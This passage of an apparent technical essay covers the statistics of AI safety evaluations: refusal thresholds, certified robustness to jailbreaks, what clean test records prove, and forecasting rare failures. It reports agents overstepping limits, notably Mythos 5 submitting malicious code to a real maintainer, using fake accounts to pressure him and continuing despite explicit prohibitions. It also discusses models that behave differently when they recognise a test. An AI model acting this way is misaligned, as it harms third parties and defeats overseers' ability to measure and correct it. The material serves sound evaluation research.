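If the steps between test conditions are too large, the data don't show how steeply a model's behavior changes. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) put AI agents in a simulated economy and tightened their cost targets in stages, until the target was 2,200 yuan while the legal minimum wage was 2,320. Seven of the eight models went from full compliance to breaking the rule in 90% to 100% of cases within one stage. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's violation rate rose gradually, to 20% and then 45%. Each of the seven thresholds lies between two stages, but the change there could be steep or gentle. The task itself also changes at 2,320, because an agent can't legally meet a target below the minimum wage. More stages on either side of that figure would show how closely each model's switch coincides with the legal limit.

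A feature may also push the model in the opposite direction from the one the tester expects. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026), someone challenged AI auditors' estimates. The agents gave way in 194 of 1,484 trials when the challenge came with a neutral sentence, and in 52 of 1,484 when it came with a hint of career rewards. A tester who had ranked the hint as stronger pressure would have plotted a curve that fell as pressure increased, when it was expected to rise.

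Some data don't follow an S-shaped curve. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) fitted curves to raters' judgments of how far models had come in recognising a problem as a conversation went on. Ratings aren't probabilities, but the fitting problem is the same. The midpoint was turn 2.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (interval 2.4 to 2.7) and turn 12.8 for GPT-5.1 Thinking (interval 2.4 to 22.9). For Claude Opus 3, the curve explained only 7% of the variation. An evaluator who reports a threshold without its interval hides these differences.

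A threshold is also specific to the wording of the scenario. *Model Hypnosis* (2026) placed lists of animals in prompts and measured their effect on models' stated preferences. The animals' effects were roughly additive on the log-odds scale, which supports using logistic curves. Rewording the text around the list shifted the log-odds strongly, but the effects remained about as additive. An evaluator should therefore fit the curve for several wordings and report how much the threshold moves.

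### Thresholds from two groups of prompts

When a feature has no natural scale, an evaluator can compare refusals of harmful and harmless requests. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which separates a model's ability to tell the groups apart from its overall readiness to refuse. Let H be the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F the share of harmless ones it refuses, and z the inverse of the normal distribution function. The standard formulas are

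sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A lower threshold means that the model refuses more of both.

The formulas help to interpret an experiment in *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but answer other political questions. They tested it on 1,539 pairs of prompts that shared a topic but differed in intent.

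| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without similar pairs | 91.9% | 32.9% | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| With similar pairs | 87.7% | 4.2% | 2.9 | 0.3 |

The second model was much better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it also had a higher threshold for refusing, so it looks slightly worse if we judge it by harmful prompts alone.

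By contrast, training only on refusals raised the share of harmful political requests that the model refused from 9.5% to 84.8%, but it also raised refusals of safe prompts in a separate test from 2% to 74%. By the same formulas, sensitivity fell from 0.7 to 0.4, so the model refused more harmful requests because it refused more of everything. Both sensitivity figures are rough, because the harmful and safe prompts covered different subjects. The formulas also assume that both groups have the same spread, the kind of assumption that Heckman criticised in studies of hiring.

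### Averaging over random changes

Randomised smoothing gives a guaranteed distance instead of an estimated one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed the best-known version in 2019 for image classifiers. The evaluator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. Let p₁ be the probability of the most common label under the noise, and p₂ that of the runner-up. The certified radius is

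R = (s/2) (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. No change to the picture smaller than R can alter the most common label. If p₁ is 99% and p₂ is 1%, R is 2.33s.

With two labels the formula becomes R = sΦ⁻¹(p₁), the distance Ford and colleagues calculated for a flat boundary. Their formula estimates how far the picture is from the original classifier's boundary, but can be wrong if the boundary curves. The certified radius holds for a boundary of any shape, but it applies only to the vote over noisy copies. The original classifier may still make a mistake well inside the radius.

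The evaluator has to estimate p₁ from samples, which limits the radius that can be certified. If all the noisy copies get the same label, 100 of them certify a radius of 1.9s with 95% confidence, 10,000 certify 3.4s and 100,000 certify 4.0s. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that certification usually takes tens to hundreds of thousands of samples per input, which is impractical for large models. The paper derives how the radius depends on the number of samples, so that evaluators can use fewer. It also certifies models against jailbreaks hidden in images, but the guarantee doesn't cover changes to the text.

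Text needs a different kind of noise. *CluCERT* (2025) describes earlier methods that replace random words with a blank, and notes that work on text is still limited and takes a lot of computation. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps the structural parts of a prompt and a random selection of its other tokens, classifies many such versions as safe or harmful, and takes a vote. The certified radius is the largest number of token edits guaranteed not to change the result.

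The guarantee works because an edit can affect a version's vote only if that version includes the edited token. Suppose a prompt has 100 such tokens, each version keeps ten of them, and at least 99% of versions count as harmful. If an attacker replaces six tokens, 52% of versions contain none of the replacements, so their votes can't change. In the worst case, the edits flip the vote in the other 48%, and 51% of all versions still count as harmful. With seven replacements, the worst case falls below half, so the certified radius is six tokens. Establishing the 99% figure with 95% confidence takes about 300 unanimous votes.

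The drawback is that the classifier gets only a tenth of the words at a time. If each version kept half of them, a single edit could affect half the votes, and the evaluator could not certify robustness to even one edit.

The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning changes. Changing "store these chemicals apart" to "store these chemicals together" takes one edit and may turn safe advice into dangerous advice. If the original prompt has a certified radius of one or more, the vote must give both versions the same label, which would then be wrong for one of them. A paraphrase or translation can keep the meaning while changing nearly every word, which puts it far outside the radius. Most jailbreaks that people write, such as a role-play or a false claim of authority, also add or change far more than six tokens.

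### Does a margin predict behaviour on new prompts?

Two studies from October 2026 tested whether a model's distance from the boundary on one prompt predicts what it does when the prompt changes. Neither involved harmful requests.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reworded 500 multiple-choice questions in six ways in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*. Qwen3-32B answered 399 of the original questions correctly, but got 193 of the 2,394 rewordings of those questions wrong (8%). The researchers measured the model's margin on each original question as the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. This margin predicted which rewordings the model would get wrong with an AUC of 0.87, on questions and kinds of rewording not used to fit the predictor. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' finding that typing errors mostly changed answers that were already close.

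The researchers also tried a more elaborate distance. They measured how far the rewording moved the model's internal state halfway through its layers, and used gradients to estimate how much of the margin that movement would use up. This distance had an AUC of only 0.68, lower than the simple margin's. Combining the simple margin with two measures of internal change raised the AUC to 0.95, and to 0.91 for another model, Gemma 4 31B. But this combination requires running the reworded prompt through the model, so an evaluator could just read the new answer.

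An internal score can also predict the behaviour of whole models. In *RAS*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a few dozen prompts to measure how strongly 18 modified versions of three open models still represented refusal. The scores correlated at 0.93 with how often each version resisted a separate set of harmful requests, and they put 127 of 153 pairs of versions in the right order. However, one Llama version behaved far less safely than its score predicted, and the score doesn't show which prompts will draw harmful responses.

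In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested how distance from the boundary affects a model's response to disagreement. They asked models for a verdict on each of 240 short moral scenarios 21 times, and measured closeness to the boundary by how the answers split. They then replayed one answer with and without an added line in which the user expressed the opposite opinion, and compared the results.

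Across ten models, the added opinion's effect on verdicts was about 40 percentage points larger near the boundary than in scenarios where all 21 answers had agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points in the ten scenarios nearest the boundary and 17.5 points in the unanimous ones. But most scenarios were unanimous, so together they still accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models the opinion affected most. In one unanimous scenario, Sonnet 5 had said all 21 times that pouring water on an open wound to clean it was acceptable, but it reversed its verdict when the user disagreed.

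These results fit the logistic curve, on which adding 3 to the margin raises one prompt's probability from 50% to 95% and another's from 1% to 17%. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the margin whether a prompt is safe from a given change without also knowing how much that change can shift the margin.

The size of that push depended on the kind of disagreement. A fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's rate of changed verdicts by 38 percentage points, while a mild challenge that named no alternative raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. Across the models, the effect of one kind of disagreement was almost unrelated to the effect of the other, so a model's rank on one is a poor guide to its rank on the other.

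Some of the unanimous scenarios may also have been closer to the boundary than they looked. When a model gives the same answer in all 21 runs, the chance of the opposite answer on the next run could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence.

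## What a record without failures can show

A developer who claims that a model will not do something usually points to tests in which it never did. Such a record can put an upper limit on how often the model fails, but it can't prove the claim.

### The rule of three

Suppose an evaluator runs a prompt n times and sees no failures. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

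(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, p could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a service that ran the prompt a million times a day would have about 10,000 failures a day. The same limit applies to the models that had no violations in 300 runs of an insider-trading scenario. On the margin scale, 300 clean runs put a prompt below −4.6, and 3,000 lower that limit only to −6.9.

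The rule assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If the judge catches only 60% of them, the limit rises to 5/n.

Doctors face this problem when a new treatment has caused no serious complications so far. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a seminal discussion of it in 1983. The paper deals with records that lack many kinds of rare failure at once. An evaluator who wants to be 95% sure that the limits on 100 kinds of failure all hold can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, which raises each limit from 3/n to about 7.6/n.

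### One prompt or many

If all 300 runs used one prompt, the 1% limit applies to that prompt's p, and the record gives no information about other prompts. If the evaluator instead drew 300 prompts at random from a stated range and ran each once, the limit applies to the average p over that range, so the model could still fail every time on nearly one prompt in 100.

Running 30 prompts ten times each gives a limit that depends on how p varies. If every prompt has the same p, the limit is still 1%. If the model always fails on some prompts and never on the rest, repeating a prompt adds nothing, and the limit on the average is 9.5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends reporting a correction from survey research, which divides the number of runs by

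1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between runs in the same group. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, 300 runs are worth about 158, and the limit is roughly 1.9%. The correction also matters when a test set contains many variants of a few templates.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that a model's response to one prompt can reveal little about its responses to similar prompts. They gave five open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 answers sampled per request at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them, though a judge checking that many answers will wrongly flag some as harmful.

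The researchers then had another model reword the requests in ordinary ways, 25 times each. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated Llama's p at about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. An evaluator who ran the original 300 times would almost certainly see no failures, but 300 runs of that rewording would produce about 84. The gap is partly due to picking the highest of 25 estimates, but ordinary sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

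To estimate such a small p without millions of runs, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weighted each harmful answer by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate a p of around one in 10,000. But the evaluator needs access to the model's weights, and the estimate will usually be too low if the altered version rarely writes the kinds of harmful answer that the original would.

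### Clean steps in a long task

An AI agent may almost never complete a dangerous task that takes many steps, so evaluators sometimes test each step separately from a prepared starting point. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a clean record on the steps implies about an agent that keeps trying. The implication depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

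Suppose a task has four steps, and the agent has a 1% chance of passing a step on each attempt. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about one in a million. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the chance is 1.8%.

The claim a clean record supports therefore depends on how much progress a failure erases. After ten clean runs at each of four steps, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues can be 97.5% confident that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts, if failures erase all progress. If failures erase none, the same bound covers only 10 attempts. Both figures rely on the untested assumption that the agent is no more likely to pass a step in real use than from the prepared starting point.

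### How much a clean record should change the odds

Kaur asks how far a clean record should shift our belief between two hypotheses, that the model fails at an elevated rate p₁ and that it fails at an acceptable rate p₀. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the record under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For no failures in n independent runs, it is

[(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

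Multiplying the odds of an elevated rate by this ratio gives the new odds. Kaur measures the change in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds.

The table applies this to 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. The acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

| Elevated rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
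|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.8 bits for acceptable | 2.8 bits for acceptable | 458 |
| 0.5% | 1.9 bits for acceptable | 0.9 bits for acceptable | 918 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 bits for acceptable | 0.6 bits for elevated | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.04 bits for acceptable | 1.0 bit for elevated | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.004 bits for acceptable | 1.0 bit for elevated | 460,514 |

When the elevated rate is 1%, a clean record divides the odds that the rate is elevated by about 14, which lowers a 50% belief to about 7%. When the elevated rate is one in 100,000, the belief should hardly move from 50%, because a model with the elevated rate would produce a clean record 99.5% of the time and a model with the acceptable rate would produce one 99.7% of the time. Even if the acceptable rate were zero, the clean record would provide only about twice as many bits of evidence.

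The table also shows that even one failure in 520 can be evidence that the model is safer. We would expect 5.2 failures at a rate of 1% and 2.6 at 0.5%. The chance of exactly one failure is 2.8% at the higher rate and 19% at the lower, so a single failure favours the lower rate. When the elevated rate is below about 0.27%, one failure is more than we would expect from the acceptable model, and it favours the elevated rate. At 1%, Kaur calls the clean record the stronger evidence, but a single failure also favours the acceptable rate.

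One failure that testers can reproduce refutes the claim that a model cannot produce some output, however many clean runs there are. Kaur gives the likelihood ratio for such a finding as 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the test would report it for a model that can't produce the output. If ε is 1%, the finding multiplies by 100 the odds that the model can produce it. A clean record barely changes those odds, because a model that can produce the output but rarely does would usually have a clean record too.

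How much evidence a developer needs depends on how harmful a mistake would be. If an unsafe release is L times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, Kaur's rule is to release the model only when the odds of an elevated rate are at most 1/L. With even starting odds and L = 100, the rule requires 915 clean prompts for an elevated rate of 1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

These numbers apply only to the kind of prompts in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble those written by people trying to cause harm.

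### Tests that distinguish safe models from unsafe ones

Kaur extends the formula to red teams that adapt to a model's replies. Let q₁ be the chance that a red-teaming campaign succeeds against a model with elevated risk, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Each failed campaign then multiplies the odds of elevated risk by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

| Success against elevated-risk models | Success against acceptable models | Evidence from one failed campaign |
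|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.2 bits |
| 90% | 85% | 0.6 bits |
| 90% | 90% | none |

The rates are invented, but they show why a high attack success rate doesn't make a test informative. An attack that works 90% of the time on safe and unsafe models alike will fail 10% of the time on both, so its failure gives no reason to think the model is safe. One failed campaign like the one in the first row gives about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts from a fixed list with an elevated rate of 0.1%.

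To estimate q₁, evaluators need a positive control, meaning a model they know has the dangerous ability or tendency. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that evaluators already know is acceptable.

Evaluators must also count campaigns, rather than prompts, as trials. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no knowledge of the first.

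### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A clean record is more informative if the evaluator can see how close each prompt came to failing. Jones and colleagues use this information from a small test to forecast the highest p among the prompts in a much larger deployment.

They convert each prompt's p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. They assume that, among the most failure-prone prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above a given value falls linearly as that value increases. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the worst prompt's −ln p by the same constant.

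Suppose the evaluator finds that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. Between these two points, −ln p falls to 0.75 times its value, from 9.2 to 6.9.

| Number of prompts | p of the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% (forecast) |

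If the evaluator had run each of the 1,000 test prompts once, the record would very probably have been clean.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all written by a language model. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and forecast too low a value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

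In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other harmful answer. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. Forecasts of whether the worst query's p would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time.

The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues also used their importance-sampling estimates to predict the worst p among unseen prompts, and their predictions were close to the actual results. But they divided the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both the test and deployment sets. Their result is therefore weak evidence about entirely new requests.

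### Forecasting more runs of the same requests

SABER, the method in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecasts how many requests in a fixed set will fail at least once if someone keeps repeating them. Putting each request's observed failure rate directly into the formula for at least one failure in K runs would give a request with no failures in 100 runs a zero probability of ever failing, because its observed rate is zero.

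SABER instead fits a Beta distribution to the failure counts of all the requests, which allows for small values of p among the clean ones. If a share A of requests has failed at least once in n runs, the forecast share for N runs is

1 − (1 − A)(n/N)^α

The Beta distribution's first parameter, α, is smaller when more requests have a p close to zero. If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in runs halves the share of requests that have never failed. So if half of the requests have no failures after 100 runs, a quarter should have none after 1,000 and an eighth after 10,000.

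The researchers tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. They used 100 runs per request to forecast the share of requests that would fail at least once in 1,000 runs. SABER's forecasts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the obvious approach. SABER's largest error was 6 points, and it tended to underestimate.

The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. The researchers suspect that it failed in the other three because too many requests had a p near zero or one. The distribution also implies that every request will fail eventually. The paper describes a variant in which some requests have a p of exactly zero, so the forecast levels off below 100%. But 100 runs can't reliably distinguish those requests from ones that rarely fail, since a request with a p of 0.1% has a 90% chance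 of producing no failures in 100 runs.

If no request has failed, SABER can't forecast failures, because the best fit sets every p to zero. An evaluator who can calculate p from token probabilities can still make a forecast from such a record using Jones and colleagues' method.

### When the tail changes shape

Each of these forecasts extends a pattern in the available data to rarer failures, so it will be wrong if the pattern changes beyond the sample. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studies how such a change affects the straight-line method.

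One danger is a rare kind of prompt that the test happens to miss. If such prompts make up a share s of all prompts, the chance that a test of M prompts contains none of them while a deployment of N prompts contains at least one is

(1 − s)^M × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

If a kind of prompt makes up one in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 prompts will include none of that kind and a deployment of 100,000 will include at least one. The fitted line would then describe only the common prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that if a model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only the common prompts can predict the rare scores.

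The forecast can also be wrong without a hidden group of prompts. It will be too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line, and too high if they rise more slowly. Random variation in the test sample also causes error. With ten scores and the usual way of fitting the line, this variation raises the forecast on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

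On real prompts, the errors were in the opposite direction. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050. Jones and colleagues had used model-written queries about one substance at a time, whereas prompts from many different users probably include more kinds that are rare.

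Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its worst scores follow the line. One version of this training changed the model very little and cut the squared forecast error on new sets of toxic prompts to about a third. The researchers tested only the kinds of prompts covered in training, and they warn that a model could learn to lower its score without becoming safer.

Comparing the test prompts with deployment prompts may not reveal the problem either. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions of scores can be almost identical by standard measures and still differ by any amount at the far end.

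### Models that recognise a test

More runs also can't fix a test that the model recognises as a test. Suppose a model recognises 99% of test runs and never fails in them, but fails in 5% of all other runs. Its failure rate in tests is 0.05%, so there is a 61% chance that 1,000 test runs will show no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, although the model will fail in 5% of runs in real use. If the model recognised every test, no number of runs would reveal a failure.

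If an evaluator knew that the model had failed to recognise exactly 1% of the runs as tests, they could correct the limit by dividing it by 0.01. This would give 30%, which is too high to be of much use. But the evaluator doesn't know this share, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users.

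The evidence from other models is mixed. According to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models misbehaved more when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing statements about being tested had at most a small effect on the answers of open reasoning models.

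*SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, found that three open models behaved differently when they seemed to suspect a test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks in which it seemed suspicious and in 39% of the others. But the researchers didn't control when the model became suspicious, and the tasks that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious hazards. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but it still carried out the dangerous instruction.

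A model's suspicion that it is being tested can be enough to make a clean record unusable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

One way to reduce the problem is to build the test from real use, as OpenAI did when it had GPT-5.6 rewrite replies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. According to the company's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, this avoids most of the cues that reveal a test. The company must then replay enough conversations and reliably find misbehaviour in them. Eshra and colleagues note that the method becomes less informative as the behaviour becomes rarer. Even a million replays without a failure would leave an upper limit of three failures per million.

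## How evaluators get from one failure to a claim about a model

One failure can be reason enough to fix a model or delay its release, even when nobody knows how often it would happen again. But evaluators need more evidence to say how the model usually behaves.

### Why one failure can matter

Attackers look for prompts on which a model is likely to fail, so good average behaviour doesn't protect against them. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in one run in 10,000 overall, but in 30% of runs on a prompt that someone has posted online. Anyone who runs that prompt ten times has a 97% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

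The chance of success also depends on the attacker. The security firm Gray Swan runs public red-teaming contests, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists 4,508 participants who sent 5.7 million messages, 2.8% of which broke a model's safeguards. If every message were equally likely to work, someone who sent 100 would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. But 74% of the participants never succeeded. Many of them may have sent only a few messages, but skill surely varied too. Results like these support claims about what a practised attacker can get out of a model, but not about how the model responds to everyone else.

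Some harms matter even if they happen only once. Nobody can take back a working recipe for a nerve agent, so a model that has written one needs better safeguards whether it would do so again in half of its runs or in one in a million. But this argument depends on how bad the harm is and applies equally to a model that almost never fails, so it can't show that the model tends to write such recipes.

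The number of failures also depends on how much people use the model. If p is one in a million and people use the model a billion times, we should expect 1,000 failures. But this p is the average over everything people actually send. A red team may find a prompt with a p of 50%, but if only one message in a billion resembles it, the prompt adds half a failure to the expected total. And a model that fails 1,000 times in a billion still behaves properly 99.9999% of the time. So the calculation supports only a claim about the number of incidents, and only if someone has measured the average p.

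### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, UK AISI gave AI agents the security challenge of retrieving protected data from a simulated network. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A person rejected the code, and eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that investigators found no real-world harm.

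Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, which attempted the challenge 43 times, a rate of 21% (95% interval about 10% to 36%). The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the model's cyber safeguards. AISI had also mistakenly set up the challenge with no apparent solution, and Cyber Daily reports that AISI thinks this pushed the agents towards more transgressive methods.

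UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces a follow-up investigation, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. The researchers replayed the worst case in simulation. During a long task, the software around a model periodically replaces the transcript with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue. They ran 25 simulations at each of nine levels of clarification.

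Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. Yet when the researchers stopped the task and asked about the attack, about four clarifications were usually enough for Mythos 5 to answer that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

With 25 attacks in 25 runs, we can be 95% confident that p was at least 89% at the highest level of clarification. The final attack was therefore likely once the model had got that far. But the replay doesn't show that the clarifications had no effect. If they had lowered the margin from 8 to 5, p would have fallen only from 99.97% to 99.3%, and all 25 runs would probably still have ended in an attack. The explicit prohibition moved the model well across the boundary, to a p between 3% and 31%.

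The replay rate also doesn't measure how often the model reaches that point. If a model reaches it in one run in 50 and then always attacks, it attacks in 2% of full runs but 100% of replays. Evaluators could replay the task from several earlier points to find where the model commits to the attack.

The result here also depends on what is counted. Across ten models, the researchers classed 42% of 2,250 replays as continued attacks, a category that includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one. Most of the models, like Mythos 5, often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. When the models were asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

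Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", because it gave bad arguments for the conclusion that let it continue. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a staged target. Every invalid argument favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. This pattern suggests motivated reasoning, but the maintainer really was human, and a weak argument for a true conclusion is harder to recognise as invalid. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, which is better evidence because a lack of ability doesn't explain it well.

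### From one incident to 100 scenarios

The same researchers then tested eight models on 100 simulated security challenges. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge. They also read the models' reasoning to see why they stopped when they did.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
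|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

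Mythos 5 attacked in most runs across scenarios with different details, so the original wording and the particular maintainer can't explain its behaviour. This is much better evidence of a tendency than the incident was. The scenarios still cover a narrow range, because every one is a security challenge in which the permitted methods seem to have failed.

The last two rows show why a rate needs some explanation. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack looked impractical, and it might well attack in an easier scenario. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs hit the transcript length limit before they had used all their turns.

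The newer Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that they also considered much more often whether their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 did so in 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change.

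The problem continues in later models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that a review of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic's report on the model gives little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed those choices, so readers can't tell whether the measured failure rate is slightly too low or far too low.

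A model may also behave worse in a test because it thinks nobody can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, which makes its 32% figure hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way about real people.

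The same improvement looked very different in Anthropic's simulations. eWeek reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs for Mythos 5 and about 30% for Mythos 5.1. The odds fell by a factor of about nine in Anthropic's simulations and about 450 in AISI's. The two groups used different scenarios and counted different actions, so both results can be right. But an evaluator who saw only AISI's figure of 0.3% would have a poor idea of what Mythos 5.1 did in Anthropic's simulations.

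Later work can reintroduce selection. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's separate report on that model, bases some of its analysis on the ten scenarios in which the model had misbehaved most often in early testing. This is a sensible way to collect reasoning to read, but the attack rate in those ten scenarios would overstate the rate in all 100.

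### Searching for kinds of query

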